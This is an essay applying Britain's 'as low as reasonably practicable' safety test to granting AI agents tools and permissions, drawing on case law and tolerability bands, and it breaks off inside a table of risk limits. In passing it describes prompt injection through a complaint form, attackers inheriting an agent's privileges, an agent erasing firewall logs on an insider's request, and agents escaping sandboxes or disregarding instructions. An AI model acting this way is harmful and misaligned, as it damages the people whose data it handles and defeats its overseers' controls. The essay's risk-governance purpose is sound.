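# Applying the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test to the tools and permissions of AI agents

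## What ALARP means and what it is to grant an agent a capability

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", is the central test of British health and safety law. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the expense and effort of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. The test comes from coal-mining law and now covers factories, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools as well as answer questions, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. ALARP is one possible way to decide which tools an agent gets.

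In an invented but ordinary case, an online retailer runs an AI agent that deals with faults in customer records, such as duplicate accounts, addresses in the wrong field, and orders attached to the wrong person. The agent can read the live customer database, which the website and warehouse constantly rely on. It drafts corrections, and someone on the operations team checks and runs them. The queue is long, so the agent requests write access, which would let it make the corrections itself. Most of them would be fine, but one badly formed command could overwrite every customer's address at once. An attacker could also hide instructions in a complaint form and get the agent to delete accounts, which is known as prompt injection. The company has to decide whether to grant the request.

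### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes hazards from risks. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for its own staff, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of how bad the harm would be. One of HSE's examples of a risk is a worker's chance of a fatal accident at work in Great Britain, which is less than one in 100,000 in a given year.

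At the retailer, the hazard is an agent that can alter live records. Hourly backups don't change that hazard, but they make the risk much lower. If the company also confines the agent to the address field and caps the number of records it can change in an hour, some chance of damage still remains, which is the residual risk.

### What the duty requires, and of whom

Under ALARP, the duty holder (the person or organisation legally responsible for the risk) must adopt a safety measure unless they can show that the sacrifice in money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company can leave out a safeguard that costs slightly more than it saves, but under ALARP it has to pay for it. HSE's examples are extreme cases, in which £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five people bruised knees, but obviously not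 too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE says there is no simple formula for making them.

ALARP allows some risk to remain, because only stopping the activity would remove it all. Harm will therefore sometimes occur even when the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Whether a retailer's agent has made mistakes, such as scrambling a few addresses, is not enough to show whether the retailer has met the test.

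The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in a 1949 coal-mining case, Edwards v National Coal Board, and Parliament later put the phrase into the general duties of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". This includes providing safe plant and safe systems of work, and arranging for safe handling and storage. The Act also covers risks to people other than employees, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with sites where a major chemical accident could happen. *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles the British government drew up with the nuclear industry and its regulators, states the underlying idea that those who create risks are responsible for managing them.

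By that reasoning, the duty over the database would fall on the retailer, because it connects the agent to the records, can refuse to, and can pay for safeguards. It would owe the duty mostly to its customers. The developer of the underlying model also made choices, and OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (2023) points out that when several parties could have limited a harm, each can blame the others. OpenAI proposes that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

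The 1974 Act, however, protects health, safety and welfare. HSE (2026) recorded in its January board minutes that the law already requires duty holders to manage the workplace risks posed by their use of AI. That would cover an agent that directs forklift trucks, but not most of what could go wrong in the retailer's customer database, such as lost orders, leaked addresses and a week of repair work. An error in a pharmacy's record of a patient's allergies would be different, because it could injure someone. Data protection law deals with some of the database harms in its own way. The retailer would therefore be adopting ALARP by choice, or because some future rule demanded it.

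ALARP would set the retailer a goal and leave it to choose the safeguards. HSE counts this freedom as a great advantage because it leaves room for innovation. *Ways of Working* adds that rules of this kind are neutral between technologies and don't need constant amendment. That is attractive for agents, since a regulation written around one year's agents would probably seem outdated the next. The drawback is uncertainty. Nuclear firms told the British government that they find it hard to know when "enough evidence is enough", and that some decisions are disproportionately cautious as a result. The retailer would have the same difficulty with less help, because there is no regulator to tell it whether an hourly cap and a backup are enough.

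### SFAIRP and ALARA

The Act doesn't use the term ALARP. It uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Strictly, SFAIRP describes how far the duty holder must go to reduce risk and ALARP describes the level of risk that results, but the difference rarely matters. HSE treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, and its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for the staff who oversee hazardous installations, states that they call for the same tests. However, some practitioners in Australia, which adopted the SFAIRP wording in its 2011 law, regard them as two different legal tests.

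ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is a similar principle used in radiation protection. It applies to doses, which a worker's badge can measure, whereas ALARP applies to risks, which somebody has to estimate. McDermott (2026) explains in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* that the United States caps a radiation worker's dose at 5,000 millirem a year and, under ALARA, also requires employers to keep doses as far below that cap as is practical. Average doses have stayed well under the cap.

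Doses are kept below a limit that is already supposed to be safe because, under the linear no-threshold model, every dose, however small, is assumed to add a proportionate risk of cancer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in 2021 that a licensee complies with ALARA by taking reasonable measures to track exposures and, where necessary, reduce them, and need not reach an absolute minimum or use every possible method. The American duty is to make "every reasonable effort", with no explicit requirement that the cost be grossly out of proportion before the employer may stop. The NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA altogether, while Britain's nuclear operators remain under both duties, ALARP for risk and ALARA for dose.

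Nothing measures the "exposure" from an hour of an agent's write access the way a dose badge measures radiation. ALARP is therefore the better fit, because it can work with rough judgements of likelihood and severity. The American arrangement of a hard limit with a duty to do better than the limit is still relevant, because British practice has something similar in its tolerability bands.

### What a company can grant

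A grant is a decision to give an agent a tool or a permission. The retailer could make at least six kinds of grant.

| Grant | What the operations agent could do with it | One way it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up any customer's record | It puts one customer's details into another's case notes |
| Writing | Correct or delete records | A faulty command changes every row |
| Spending | Issue refunds | A fraudster with a good story collects a hundred of them |
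| Messaging | Email customers | It sends a false cancellation notice to the whole list |
| Running code | Write and run its own repair scripts | A script reaches files that nobody meant to expose |
| Acting without approval | Do any of these with no human check beforehand | An error spreads before anyone sees it |

Permission to act without approval removes a check from all the tools an agent already has, so it isn't really a tool itself. The operations agent is asking both for the power to change records and for permission to do so without a colleague reading each change first.

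Capabilities can be riskier together than separately. An agent that can read a database but can't send anything out is hard to use for stealing data, and so is one that can send email but has no access to sensitive data. An attacker can use an agent with both capabilities to read the data and send it out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of its privileges. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

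Another of the agencies' scenarios is closer to the retailer's case. A company gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to its file systems. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The scenario would fit the retailer's operations agent if the firewall logs were replaced with a customer's complaint history.

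The word "capability" can mean either a model's ability or the access a company grants it. The model inside the operations agent could write a command to delete the customer table before anyone gave it a password. That ability comes from training, and a company that buys the model has little control over it. The company does decide what access to grant, and it can withdraw that access the same day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go as far as to say that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce.

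A stronger model can do more, good or bad, with the same write access, and it may also get past the limits on its access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports an August 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that agents can discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them and so escape from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Refusing to grant a capability therefore lowers the risk a great deal but doesn't guarantee that the agent will never gain it.

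### Least privilege, and the question it leaves open

Security engineers already follow a rule called least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call strict adherence to this rule critical for agents. Their examples of failure are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising a report by Britain's data protection regulator, gives the same rule for data and adds that the technical architecture should enforce it.

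The retailer should follow least privilege, since an agent that corrects addresses doesn't need payment details. But whether the rule allows write access depends on how the company describes the task. Write access would break the rule if the agent's task is to draft corrections, which only requires reading, but would satisfy it if the task is to make them. Least privilege limits an agent's access to what its task needs, but gives no guidance on how to describe the task or whether the task is worth the risk.

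The security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive task could be eliminated. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises organisations to start by assessing how much autonomy a system needs, and to keep checking that the autonomy they have granted is proportionate to their risk tolerance. The first piece of advice probably rules out using an agent on the retailer's live customer database, which is sensitive however good the safeguards are. The NCSC's advice is more flexible, but the retailer has to work out its own risk tolerance.

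ALARP can help the retailer decide whether to keep a human to run each correction. The human is a safety measure, so the retailer must keep them unless the cost of the staff hours is grossly out of proportion to the risk. It is less clear that ALARP can settle whether the task is worth doing at all. Radiation protection treats that as a separate question. The principles of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, as listed by the NRC, separate "justification" (whether the practice does more good than harm) from "optimisation", the principle to which ALARA belongs. The tolerability bands in the British scheme partly address the question by ruling out some risks whatever the benefit.

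### The parts of an ALARP decision, in order

Applying ALARP to a single agent permission is a proposal, and there seems to be no published case of a company doing it. The nearest discussions concern whole systems. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argued for ALARP as the test of acceptable risk for high-risk AI under European law. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) brings ALARP into safety cases for the most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts ALARP among the traditional tools for deciding which risks to accept, but finds that the leading AI companies rely on capability thresholds, which are set levels of model ability.

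ALARP may be easier to apply to a permission than to the release of a whole model. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity of a deployment look infinite, which leaves little that can be weighed against it. If an agent has access to a retailer's customer database, the worst outcome is bad, but the retailer could estimate its cost.

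The Ministry of Defence (2019) teaches its project teams a sequence that begins with identifying hazards, goes on to estimating, evaluating and reducing the risk, and finishes with risk acceptance and the safety case. Adapted to the retailer, a decision would use the parts of ALARP like this:

1. **Duty.** The company establishes who is creating the risk and must therefore control it.
2. **Tolerability bands.** It fixes, before looking at the request, which risks are unacceptable, which are tolerable if ALARP and which are broadly acceptable.
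3. **Risk estimate.** It works out how likely write access is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, over and above what the agent could already do.
4. **Relevant good practice.** It puts in place the established controls that a competent regulator would expect to find, whatever else it decides.
5. **Gross disproportion test.** It takes each further measure in turn and adopts it unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk removed.
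6. **Risk acceptance.** A named person with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk, in writing, or refuses the grant.

In practice the company would repeat the assessment. If the gross disproportion test leads it to add an hourly cap on changes, its risk estimate is out of date, and the next measure will reduce risk by less than it would have without the cap. HSE expects duty holders to review from time to time what new controls have become available, and it changes its own view of what is ALARP when evidence shows that a hazard is greater or smaller than people thought. A new model inside the same agent would be a good reason to reassess the risk.

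## How courts have interpreted "reasonably practicable"

The 1974 Act doesn't define "reasonably practicable", so its meaning comes from judges, who worked it out over roughly sixty years, mostly in cases about mines, factories and building sites. Part of it is still in dispute. There seems to be no ruling yet on an AI agent, so a company that applied ALARP to an agent's permissions would have to reason from these older cases.

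Some of the cases are criminal prosecutions and others are claims for compensation. Breaching the Act's general duties is a crime, but it doesn't by itself entitle an injured person to damages. The British compensation cases described here all arose under earlier mining and factory laws that also used the phrase "reasonably practicable".

### Two roof falls

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall had seemed strong, but it contained a hidden "glassy slant", a slippery surface that stops rock from binding to the rock beside it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of such roads secure, unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that if it had to prop this road, it would have to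 prop every road in every mine, which would cost too much.

In 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument. The Board only had to prop the roads that needed it, and it had never weighed the risk on those roads against the cost of securing them. Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of the phrase has been the starting point ever since, and barristers at Old Square Chambers call it the classic statement. He held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability by showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

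Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a mine owner won. A roof fall had killed a miner, and the cause was again a hidden flaw, called "slickenside", which nobody knew how to detect in advance. The claim was that the owner could have propped all the roofs. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed, for reasons the UK Supreme Court later set out in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). Lord Reid started from the rule that an owner must take any practicable precaution unless it would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He thought propping would be unreasonable because the danger was very rare and the expense, though not prohibitive, was considerable. Props also would not have come close to giving complete protection, and they would have made the miners feel safer than they were. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice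 could settle every case by itself.

The retailer with the database agent could easily make the Coal Board's argument that if a person has to check this agent's corrections, a person will have to check everything that every agent in the company does. Under Edwards, the company must look at the particular permission and ask what a check would cost there. Marshall would help the retailer resist a weak safeguard, such as a supplier's second AI model that reviews each correction but misses most of the bad ones, while staff stop looking because they trust it. That model would have the same faults as the props. In either case, the retailer must weigh the risk against the cost of the safeguard before it grants the permission, because doing so for the first time after the addresses have vanished is too late.

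### Unforeseen events and trivial risks

In both mines the flaw in the rock was invisible. Later courts had to decide how far an unexpected danger excuses a firm. This question will matter a great deal for AI agents, because companies use them partly to avoid spelling out every step in advance.

In Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories (1990), a contractor's employees broke safety rules while cleaning a paint-spray booth at the carmaker's plant, and a flash fire killed one of them. The House of Lords held that Austin Rover had committed no offence, because it had no reason to expect the men to misuse the booth in this way. Lord Goff reasoned, in a passage the UK Supreme Court later quoted, that a court must weigh the likelihood of the risk against the cost and effort of eliminating it. If a firm couldn't have foreseen an event, its likelihood would have seemed close to nil at the time,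 and an expensive precaution against it would have seemed unreasonable.

R v HTM (2006) extended this to a firm's own workers. According to the law firm CMS, two experienced men at motorway roadworks moved a mobile lighting tower without first lowering the lights, contrary to accepted practice. The tower hit overhead power lines and both men died. An article on the legal site Mondaq adds that moving the tower while it was raised went against their training and the written instructions on it. A 1999 regulation denies employers a defence "by reason of any act or default" of an employee, and the prosecution wanted to stop HTM from using the men's actions as evidence. The Court of Appeal followed Lord Goff and let HTM put the evidence to the jury as part of its case that it had taken all reasonable steps, and the jury acquitted the firm.

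The courts also set a lower limit on what counts as a risk. In R v Porter (2008), an unsupervised young pupil lost his footing on a step between two playgrounds and later died. A jury convicted the headmaster, but the Court of Appeal set the conviction aside because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk, as opposed to the everyday chance of a child falling off a step.

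A gate installer had less success in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). A nine-year-old boy leaned through the gap between an electric gate and its pillar and pressed the exit button on the far side. The gate opened and crushed him. The trial judge stopped the case on this charge, partly because he thought the firm couldn't have foreseen the risk, and there was evidence that installers commonly put the button there. The Court of Appeal restored the charge, holding that the prosecution had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, and that a gap a child could reach through was enough to raise a case.

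Less than two years later, the Court of Appeal softened that ruling in R v Tangerine Confectionery (2011), a case in which a worker had died after becoming trapped in a jelly-bean machine. The court upheld the company's conviction, but Local Government Lawyer reports that it also held foreseeability to be relevant to whether there was a risk in the first place. Foreseeability matters because a risk assessment is an exercise in foresight. The prosecution still doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen the particular accident, or even that an accident happened. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* quotes the court as saying that causing the injury "is not an ingredient of either offence".

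So an unforeseen behaviour would excuse a firm only if the kind of danger was unforeseeable too. Suppose the retailer's agent decides that foreign phone numbers are errors and deletes them all. Nobody at the company had thought of that, but anyone could have foreseen that an agent with write access to the whole table might make a sweeping mistake. The retailer would have a better excuse if the agent had used an unknown flaw in the database software to reach the payment records. Even this excuse is becoming weaker, because the NCSC's warning about agents escaping their sandboxes has put companies on notice.

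It would also be risky to rely on HTM by arguing that the agent's instructions forbade bulk changes. The two men in that case were trained, and their lives depended on following the instruction, so HTM could plausibly say that it didn't expect them to ignore it. But companies know that AI agents sometimes disregard instructions, so a written prohibition would count for much less than a technical limit that the agent can't exceed.

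The closest case to a misbehaving AI agent is perhaps Mains v Uniroyal Englebert Tyres (1995), a Scottish case in which a machine moved suddenly and trapped a man's hand. Nobody found out why it moved, and both sides accepted that the movement was unforeseeable. The court held that the workplace was still unsafe, and that foreseeability mattered only to whether the employer could reasonably have done more. In 2011 the majority of the UK Supreme Court disapproved of that approach to the extent that it treated safety as absolute, regardless of what was known at the time.

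Some duties apply even when compliance is not reasonably practicable. In *R v Electricity North West Ltd* (2018), a linesman clearing ivy from a pole sawed through his safety belt and fell to his death. The jury acquitted the company of breaching its general duty but convicted it of failing to plan the work properly. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the rules on working at height impose a strict duty to plan, whether or not a risk was foreseeable. Parliament could impose a similar duty for AI agents, for example by requiring a tested way to undo an agent's changes. The retailer could not then defend itself by showing that it had never expected to need one.

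### Who has to prove what

The prosecution in a criminal case normally has to prove everything, but section 40 of the 1974 Act makes the accused prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Defendants have repeatedly challenged this reverse burden of proof.

Mr Davies ran a plant-hire firm. A reversing JCB digger crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death, and a jury convicted him. He argued in R v Davies (2002) that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal conceded that it made an inroad. A jury that wasn't sure whether Davies could have done more would have to convict him if he hadn't shown that he couldn't. But the court found the inroad justified, for reasons that the Court of Appeal's *R v AH Ltd* (2021) summarises:

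- People in charge of a business have chosen to work in a regulated field and must accept the controls that come with it.
- The prosecution must still prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was not met.
- The defendant knows the facts. In complicated cases the defendant may be the only one with the relevant expertise.
- If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would turn into an argument about what the authorities thought the firm should have done.
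- The defendant didn't face prison.

The House of Lords approved this result in R v Chargot (2008). A dumper truck had tipped over on a construction site and buried its driver in soil. There were no witnesses, and CMS's *R v Chargot* notes that investigators never established the precise cause. The employer complained that the prosecution hadn't identified what it did wrong. Lord Hope replied that the Act requires employers to achieve a result, people's safety, but leaves the means to them. Where someone has been hurt at work, the injury will often be enough to show that the employer failed to achieve that result, and the employer must then justify itself. Where nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must identify the risk and show how the employer failed in its duty. Lord Hope also said that the Act concerns material risks and doesn't aim to eliminate all risk.

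By then Parliament had introduced prison sentences of up to two years, which removed the last of the reasons given in Davies. In 2021 a nursing home company and one of its directors brought another challenge to section 40, after a resident died from burns suffered in a scalding bath. They argued that the section forced them to disprove part of the offence. The Court of Appeal held that Chargot settled the matter and that the burden was not disproportionate.

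The trial judge in the Electricity North West case put the general duty to the jury as two questions that would apply easily to an agent. For example, the Act could apply to a pharmacy that lets an agent change patients' allergy records. The prosecution would first have to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that this permission exposed patients to a material risk. The pharmacy would then have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. Being unable to explain the agent's action would not help the pharmacy, just as the unexplained dumper truck accident did not help Chargot. The pharmacy could also be guilty before any patient was harmed, although the prosecution would then have to specify the risk.

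Most of the reasoning in Davies suits agents well. The pharmacy chose to connect the agent, and it holds the logs, the list of permissions and the record of what it considered before the grant, which an outside investigator would struggle to reconstruct. The argument from knowledge is weaker for the model itself, because a pharmacy that rents a model from an AI company may know no more than the prosecutor about how it behaves. The people who do know are at the AI company. But the pharmacy only has to show what it did about the agent's access and whether more was reasonable, which it can do from its own knowledge without explaining the model.

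### Relying on the official guidance of the day

Official guidance for AI agents is new and changes quickly. Baker v Quantum Clothing, a case about noise in the knitting factories of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire, mainly helps to answer whether a firm can safely rely on such guidance.

Mrs Baker worked in noise of around 85 decibels for 18 years, until 1989, and suffered slight hearing loss. She claimed under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. A 1972 government code of practice had set a recommended limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, but it included a warning that this limit wouldn't remove all risk, because some people's ears are more easily damaged. From 1976, employers could use a British Standard to calculate roughly how many workers would suffer hearing loss.

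The Court of Appeal found for her. It held that a workplace's safety doesn't depend on what people thought at the time, and that the employer could have done the calculation and handed out ear protectors. The UK Supreme Court reversed this by three to two. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. Lord Dyson added that clear official guidance based on up-to-date expert advice is likely to settle which risks are acceptable and what a reasonable employer must do.

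Lord Dyson also said that following a code might be no defence to a negligence claim if interested parties had lobbied to lower its standards, if everyone in the field had been apathetic about the danger, or if the code had fallen behind the technology. An employer must act on any knowledge it has beyond what is in the code. Two of the larger firms, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had realised by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels was damaging some workers' hearing. The majority held that they should have acted by the start of 1985, five years before ordinary employers had to.

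The two dissenting judges criticised the employers much more strongly. Lord Kerr pointed out that the code was, in its own words, "a blueprint for action", and that a firm could hardly rely on it as a defence while ignoring the warning printed in it. He was scathing about an expert who had advised the industry for years, and who accepted that he had been telling employers how to comply with the code when they should have been asking how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers. The trial judge had also found that cost was no valid reason for withholding ear protection.

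If a court took the majority's approach, a retailer that followed the security agencies' 2026 guidance on agents would be in a fairly strong position, at least for a while. That guidance may be out of date within a year, whereas the guidance on noise stood for more than fifteen. Lord Dyson's exceptions would probably come up often, especially if AI companies had a large part in drafting the standard. A firm that keeps good logs could also find itself in the position of Courtaulds and Pretty Polly. Once the retailer's records show the agent attempting bulk deletions, the retailer knows of a risk that the guidance may not cover, and it can't go on relying on the guidance alone.

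### "An unjustified gloss"

Baker also put the gross disproportion test in doubt. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had relied on older cases to say that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could refuse a precaution. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires employers only to do all that is reasonably practicable. If he is right, Asquith's test from 1949 is too strict, and a firm could refuse a safeguard whose burden was out of proportion to its benefit, even if not grossly so.

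Lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reported the case as establishing that the disproportion "need not be gross". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), written for the law firm Burges Salmon, likewise treats the remark as a statement by the highest court about the test. The UK Supreme Court judgments make this reading hard to accept without qualification.

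| Judge | Decided for | On gross disproportion |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Mance | The employers | Calls the requirement of a substantial disproportion an unjustified gloss |
| Lord Dyson | The employers | Adopts the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself, and treats Edwards as the classic account |
| Lord Saville | The employers | Agrees with both of them and doesn't mention the point |
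| Lord Kerr | Mrs Baker | Holds that the employer must show a gross disproportion |
| Lord Clarke | Mrs Baker | Relies on Lord Kerr's passage |

In English law, later courts must follow the reasoning necessary to a decision. Other remarks, known as obiter dicta, can be persuasive but aren't binding. The majority had already found Mrs Baker's workplace safe by the standards of the time, so her employer didn't need the defence of reasonable practicability. Lord Mance and Lord Dyson both said that the question did not arise. The remark also concerned the Factories Act 1961, not the 1974 Act. However, Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*, suggested soon after the judgment that it might affect how courts read other statutes. Lord Saville's agreement with Lord Mance's reasons can also be counted as support for the remark.

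Gross disproportion seems to remain the test. Two judges clearly endorsed it, and only one clearly rejected it, in a passage that didn't affect the result. HSE still uses it. But the doubt is serious enough that a 2025 review of nuclear regulation proposed legislation to change the test. For an agent's permissions, the difference would matter when a precaution costs moderately more than the harm it is likely to prevent. If a human check cost one and a half times that harm, the retailer would probably have to keep it under Edwards but could probably drop it under Lord Mance's reading.

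### Europe and Australia

The British test has also survived the opposite challenge, that it is too lenient on employers. A European directive of 1989 required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work, with a narrow exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The European Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" was a wider exception than the directive allowed, and took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice. In Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05, 2007), the court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that the directive required employers to be liable without fault, or that British law fell short of it. The British government had relied on Asquith's wording, telling the court that an employer could escape liability only by showing a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice. Lord Mance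 criticised that reading four years later.

Australian judges have tended to put less weight on the "gross disproportion" formula. In Slivak v Lurgi (2001), an injured worker sued the designer of a structure he was helping to erect. Justice Gaudron of the High Court found it surprising that such ordinary words had needed so much interpretation. She took three propositions from the cases, and none of the three uses the word "gross". The phrase is narrower than "physically possible", a court must judge by what people knew at the time, and it must balance the likelihood of the risk against the cost, time and trouble of averting it.

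Australia's lawmakers then put it back. The model Work Health and Safety Act of 2011 is a common text that every state and territory except Victoria has since adopted. Section 18 defines "reasonably practicable" as what a person could reasonably have done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including:

1. how likely the hazard or risk is to occur;
2. how much harm it might do;
3. what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and about ways of removing or reducing it;
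4. whether suitable ways of doing so are available;
5. the cost of those ways, including whether it is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

Section 18 deliberately puts cost last, so the duty holder may consider it only after assessing the risk and the available remedies. The section settles in Australia what Baker left uncertain in Britain, although it makes gross disproportion one matter to weigh among several rather than the whole test. Section 18 would also be the more convenient text for a company writing an internal rule about agents. The third item covers what the company ought to know about its agent, which gives the company a reason to test the agent before granting it any tools or permissions.

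The Australian case that bears most on AI is Baiada Poultry v The Queen (2012). Baiada hired specialist contractors to catch chickens on farms and truck them to its plant. One of the contractors' workers died in a forklift accident during loading, and a jury in Victoria convicted Baiada of failing to provide a safe workplace. The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not properly told the jury to consider whether Baiada had done all that was reasonably practicable by engaging experienced contractors and relying on them to do the work safely. The majority also observed that a prosecutor doesn't prove a breach merely by showing that the firm could have taken a further step that might have helped. A similar firm would find it harder to win in Britain, where the defendant bears the burden of proof on this point, than in Australia, where the prosecution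 does.

A company that buys an agent is in something like Baiada's position. It knows much less about the model than the vendor does, so it is sensible to rely on the vendor's testing. The Baiada decision suggests that this reliance can count in the company's favour, but it wouldn't be enough on its own for the retailer. Baiada's contractors were experts in the job that went wrong, whereas the vendor is an expert on the model. It has probably never seen the retailer's database, doesn't know how good the backups are and didn't decide to grant write access. British law is also stricter about delegating the duty. Lord Mance described the duty in the Factories Act as non-delegable, meaning that the employer stays responsible whether it uses its own staff or independent contractors.

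The vendor may have a separate duty. According to a government answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, section 6 of the 1974 Act requires suppliers to do whatever testing is necessary to ensure that an article for use at work is safe. The Act defines such an article as plant, or a component of plant. A warehouse robot clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a language model rented over the internet does. Even where section 6 applies, the employer still has its own duty.

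### How far the duty reaches agents today

HSE's current statement on AI requires an employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work to carry out a risk assessment and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE says this should include dealing with cyber security threats, which seems to cover an attacker who hides instructions for an agent in a document. The statement covers AI in general and doesn't mention agents or their permissions. HSE plans to publish guidance during 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI.

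The Act protects people, not data or money, so whether it covers a tool depends on whether someone could be harmed, whatever kind of tool it is. Write access to a database is covered at the pharmacy, where a wrong record could harm a person, but not at the retailer.

If the retailer's agent deleted every order placed in December, the company might go bankrupt without committing an offence under the 1974 Act. The customers would have to rely on contract and data protection law, neither of which requires the retailer to prove that a further safeguard would have been grossly disproportionate. The Act could still apply if the agent shared a login with the warehouse system and could start the machinery while someone was repairing it.

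## Tolerability bands and where a grant would fall in them

A risk may still be too high to run after every safeguard that justifies its cost is in place. British regulators judge this using three tolerability bands: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. They have set numerical boundaries for risks of death, but there are no agreed numbers for an agent's write access to a database, so the retailer would have to draw its own bands.

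### What each band requires

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. An activity in the unacceptable band must stop, however large its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk enough or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. People put up with risks in the tolerable band to get something they want, such as jobs or electricity, but they expect the duty holder to assess each risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time. Risks in the broadly acceptable band are like the ones people ignore in daily life, and HSE doesn't usually press for further precautions against them.

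The legal duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable applies in all three bands, so a firm with a tiny risk must still take a cheap precaution. The bands are policy, and they mainly affect how hard the regulator presses firms to reduce risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has been separate from HSE since 2014, follows the same scheme. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), for a risk in the lowest band, inspectors check that the operator's figures are sound and then generally take no further action. In the middle band, they examine whether the operator has shown that the risk is ALARP.

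ONR considers shutting down any plant in the top band. The plant may continue only if the operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and ONR also wants a plan to reduce it later. This exception exists partly because some nuclear stores hold dangerous material that would remain there after a shutdown. A company can nearly always disconnect an agent, so the retailer could rarely rely on this exception.

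HSE arrived at three bands by combining approaches it found unsatisfactory on their own. A pure cost-benefit test allows any level of risk to one person if the benefits to others are large enough. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology ignores cost, and HSE's example is a furniture maker who has to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory. A fixed right to protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. In the combined scheme, the right to protection sets the upper limit, and below it decisions depend mostly on weighing costs and benefits.

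### Sizewell and after

The bands originated in a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. He thought such judgements should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. Until then, experts had largely discussed the subject among themselves, and some said openly that most people would rather believe there was no risk.

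HSE responded with a document for the general public, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), and revised it in 1992 after another inquiry, into a planned station at Hinkley Point. The document distinguishes people who accept a risk, and are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is", from people who tolerate one, and expect somebody to watch it and reduce it further when possible. The 2001 document extended the scheme from nuclear power to hazards in general. HSE is moving the framework to its website and doesn't intend to change the principles (HSE, 2025).

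### The numerical limits

The figures below are chances per year. The first two rows give one person's risk of death, and the others give the chance of a single large accident.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accident killing 50 or more people, from one major industrial activity (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 | No figure |
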